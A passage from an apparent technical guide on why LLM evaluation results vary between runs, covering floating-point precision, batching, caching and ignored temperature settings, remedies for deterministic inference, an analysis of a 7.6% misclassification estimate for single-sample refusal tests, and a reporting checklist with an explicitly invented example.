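| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, so small differences have more chances to change a token. AIME also has only 30 problems, so 9 percentage points is fewer than three problems.

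An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why greedy decoding is so sensitive to small changes in probability. In one run, the next token had a 49.75% chance of being "know" and a 43.91% chance of being "have". In another, the chances were 46.64% and 46.65%. Sampling would have picked "know" about 3 percentage points less often in the second run, whereas greedy decoding switched from "know" to "have".

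*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of greedy responses differed. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. But different text often has the same outcome. On HumanEval, only 26.2% of that model's programs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% had the same test result.

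Other settings can have similar effects. Servers often cache the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this can change a response at temperature 0 even when the server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Some providers ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that a temperature of 0 had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models or DeepSeek R1 and produced no error message. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 on such a model to get greedy decoding may be sampling without knowing it. Providers can also update a model without changing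 its name, in which case no setting will restore the old responses.

Several remedies work when the evaluator runs the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions. All 1,000 responses became identical, but the time for a test workload rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. That version also makes sampled responses repeatable by giving each request its own random seed. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed repeatable output reduced the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

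Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, or a variant that saves memory by storing the model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Du and colleagues repeat only the last calculation in FP32, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. On one type of processor, this raised exact agreement between the formats by 22 to 36 points and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

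With a closed model, the evaluator can at least run the reference model twice and count how many labels change, which shows how much of a measured difference arises without any tuning. Alternating requests to the two models also helps, because a change in server load then affects both. If the provider's set-up seems to alter refusals, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) recommends checking whether ordinary answers change just as often, since the model may be sensitive to the set-up in general.

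### The 7.6% estimate

Larsen estimates that safety tests with one response per request misclassify 7.6% of requests. (The paper's abstract gives 92.5% agreement, which implies 7.5%.) The estimate comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone. Larsen took its 20 responses to each harmful request, five at each of the four temperatures, and used the labels of a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The most common of the 20 labels counted as correct. Larsen then drew responses at random and checked how often the label of one response, or the most common label of three, differed from it. The calculation at a single temperature used the five responses at that temperature:

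| Temperature | Wrong label, one response | Wrong label, three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| All four pooled | 7.5% | 4.9% |

The 7.6% error rate therefore applies to a response drawn at an unknown temperature, which is not how most evaluators test. At a fixed temperature, the error may be much smaller or somewhat larger. The single-temperature figures are probably also too low, because the drawn response is one of the five that determine the correct label.

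"Misclassified" here means only that the label differs from the majority label. A request that the model refuses 12 times and fulfils 8 times counts as refused, though many users would get help. The choice of judge matters at least as much, since Larsen's two judges gave different labels to 10.9% of responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

If a model refuses each request 90% of the time, sampling one response per request gives the less common label, "not a refusal", for about a tenth of the requests, but the average refusal rate over many requests is still close to 90%. The overall refusal rate therefore does not have an error of 7.6 points.

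Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. Broadwater does the opposite, taking 100 samples per prompt at $T = 0$, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, arguing that fewer samples are enough to reveal occasional failures when responses vary more. But finding no failures in 20 samples only puts an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate for that prompt, so Larsen's advice seems safer.

### Reporting checklist

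The table lists what a report on a behavioural gap should contain, with an invented example for a model tuned to correct users' false claims. Intervals are at 95% confidence.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned model before and after DPO with β = 0.1; one training run |
| Behaviour and grader | The reply corrects the false claim; the grading model agreed with a person on 94 of 100 replies |
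| Prompts | 200 unrelated false claims, the same for both models; no system prompt |
| Decoding | Greedy, and T = 1 without top-p or top-k; limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off under 1% of replies from either model |
| Samples per prompt | 1 greedy, 10 at T = 1 |
| System | Software version, processor, BF16, batch size 16, date of the runs |
| Sampled rates | 32.0% before, 41.0% after; gap +9.0 points (5.7 to 12.3), paired by prompt |
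| Greedy rates | 27.0% before, 30.5% after; gap +3.5 points (−0.7 to 7.7) |
| Greedy changes | 13 prompts towards correction, 6 away; McNemar p = 0.17 |
| Sampled gap minus greedy gap | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Repeat of the greedy reference run | 5 of 200 labels changed |
| Scores of fixed responses | Median log-odds of correction up by 0.5; ranking flipped on 11 of 200 pairs |
| Rare side effect: insulting the user | No case on any of the 200 prompts in 10 samples each; one-sided upper bound of 1.5% of prompts |

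In this example, tuning made corrections more common at $T = 1$, by roughly 6 to 12 points on prompts of this kind. The greedy result is compatible with a rise of almost 8 points, so it does not show that the greedy rate stayed the same. The greedy gap is probably smaller than the sampled one, but the interval for the difference comes close to zero. Five labels changed when the same model ran twice, so some of the 19 greedy changes between the two models may not come from tuning. The intervals cover only this training run, and a run with another random seed could give a different gap.
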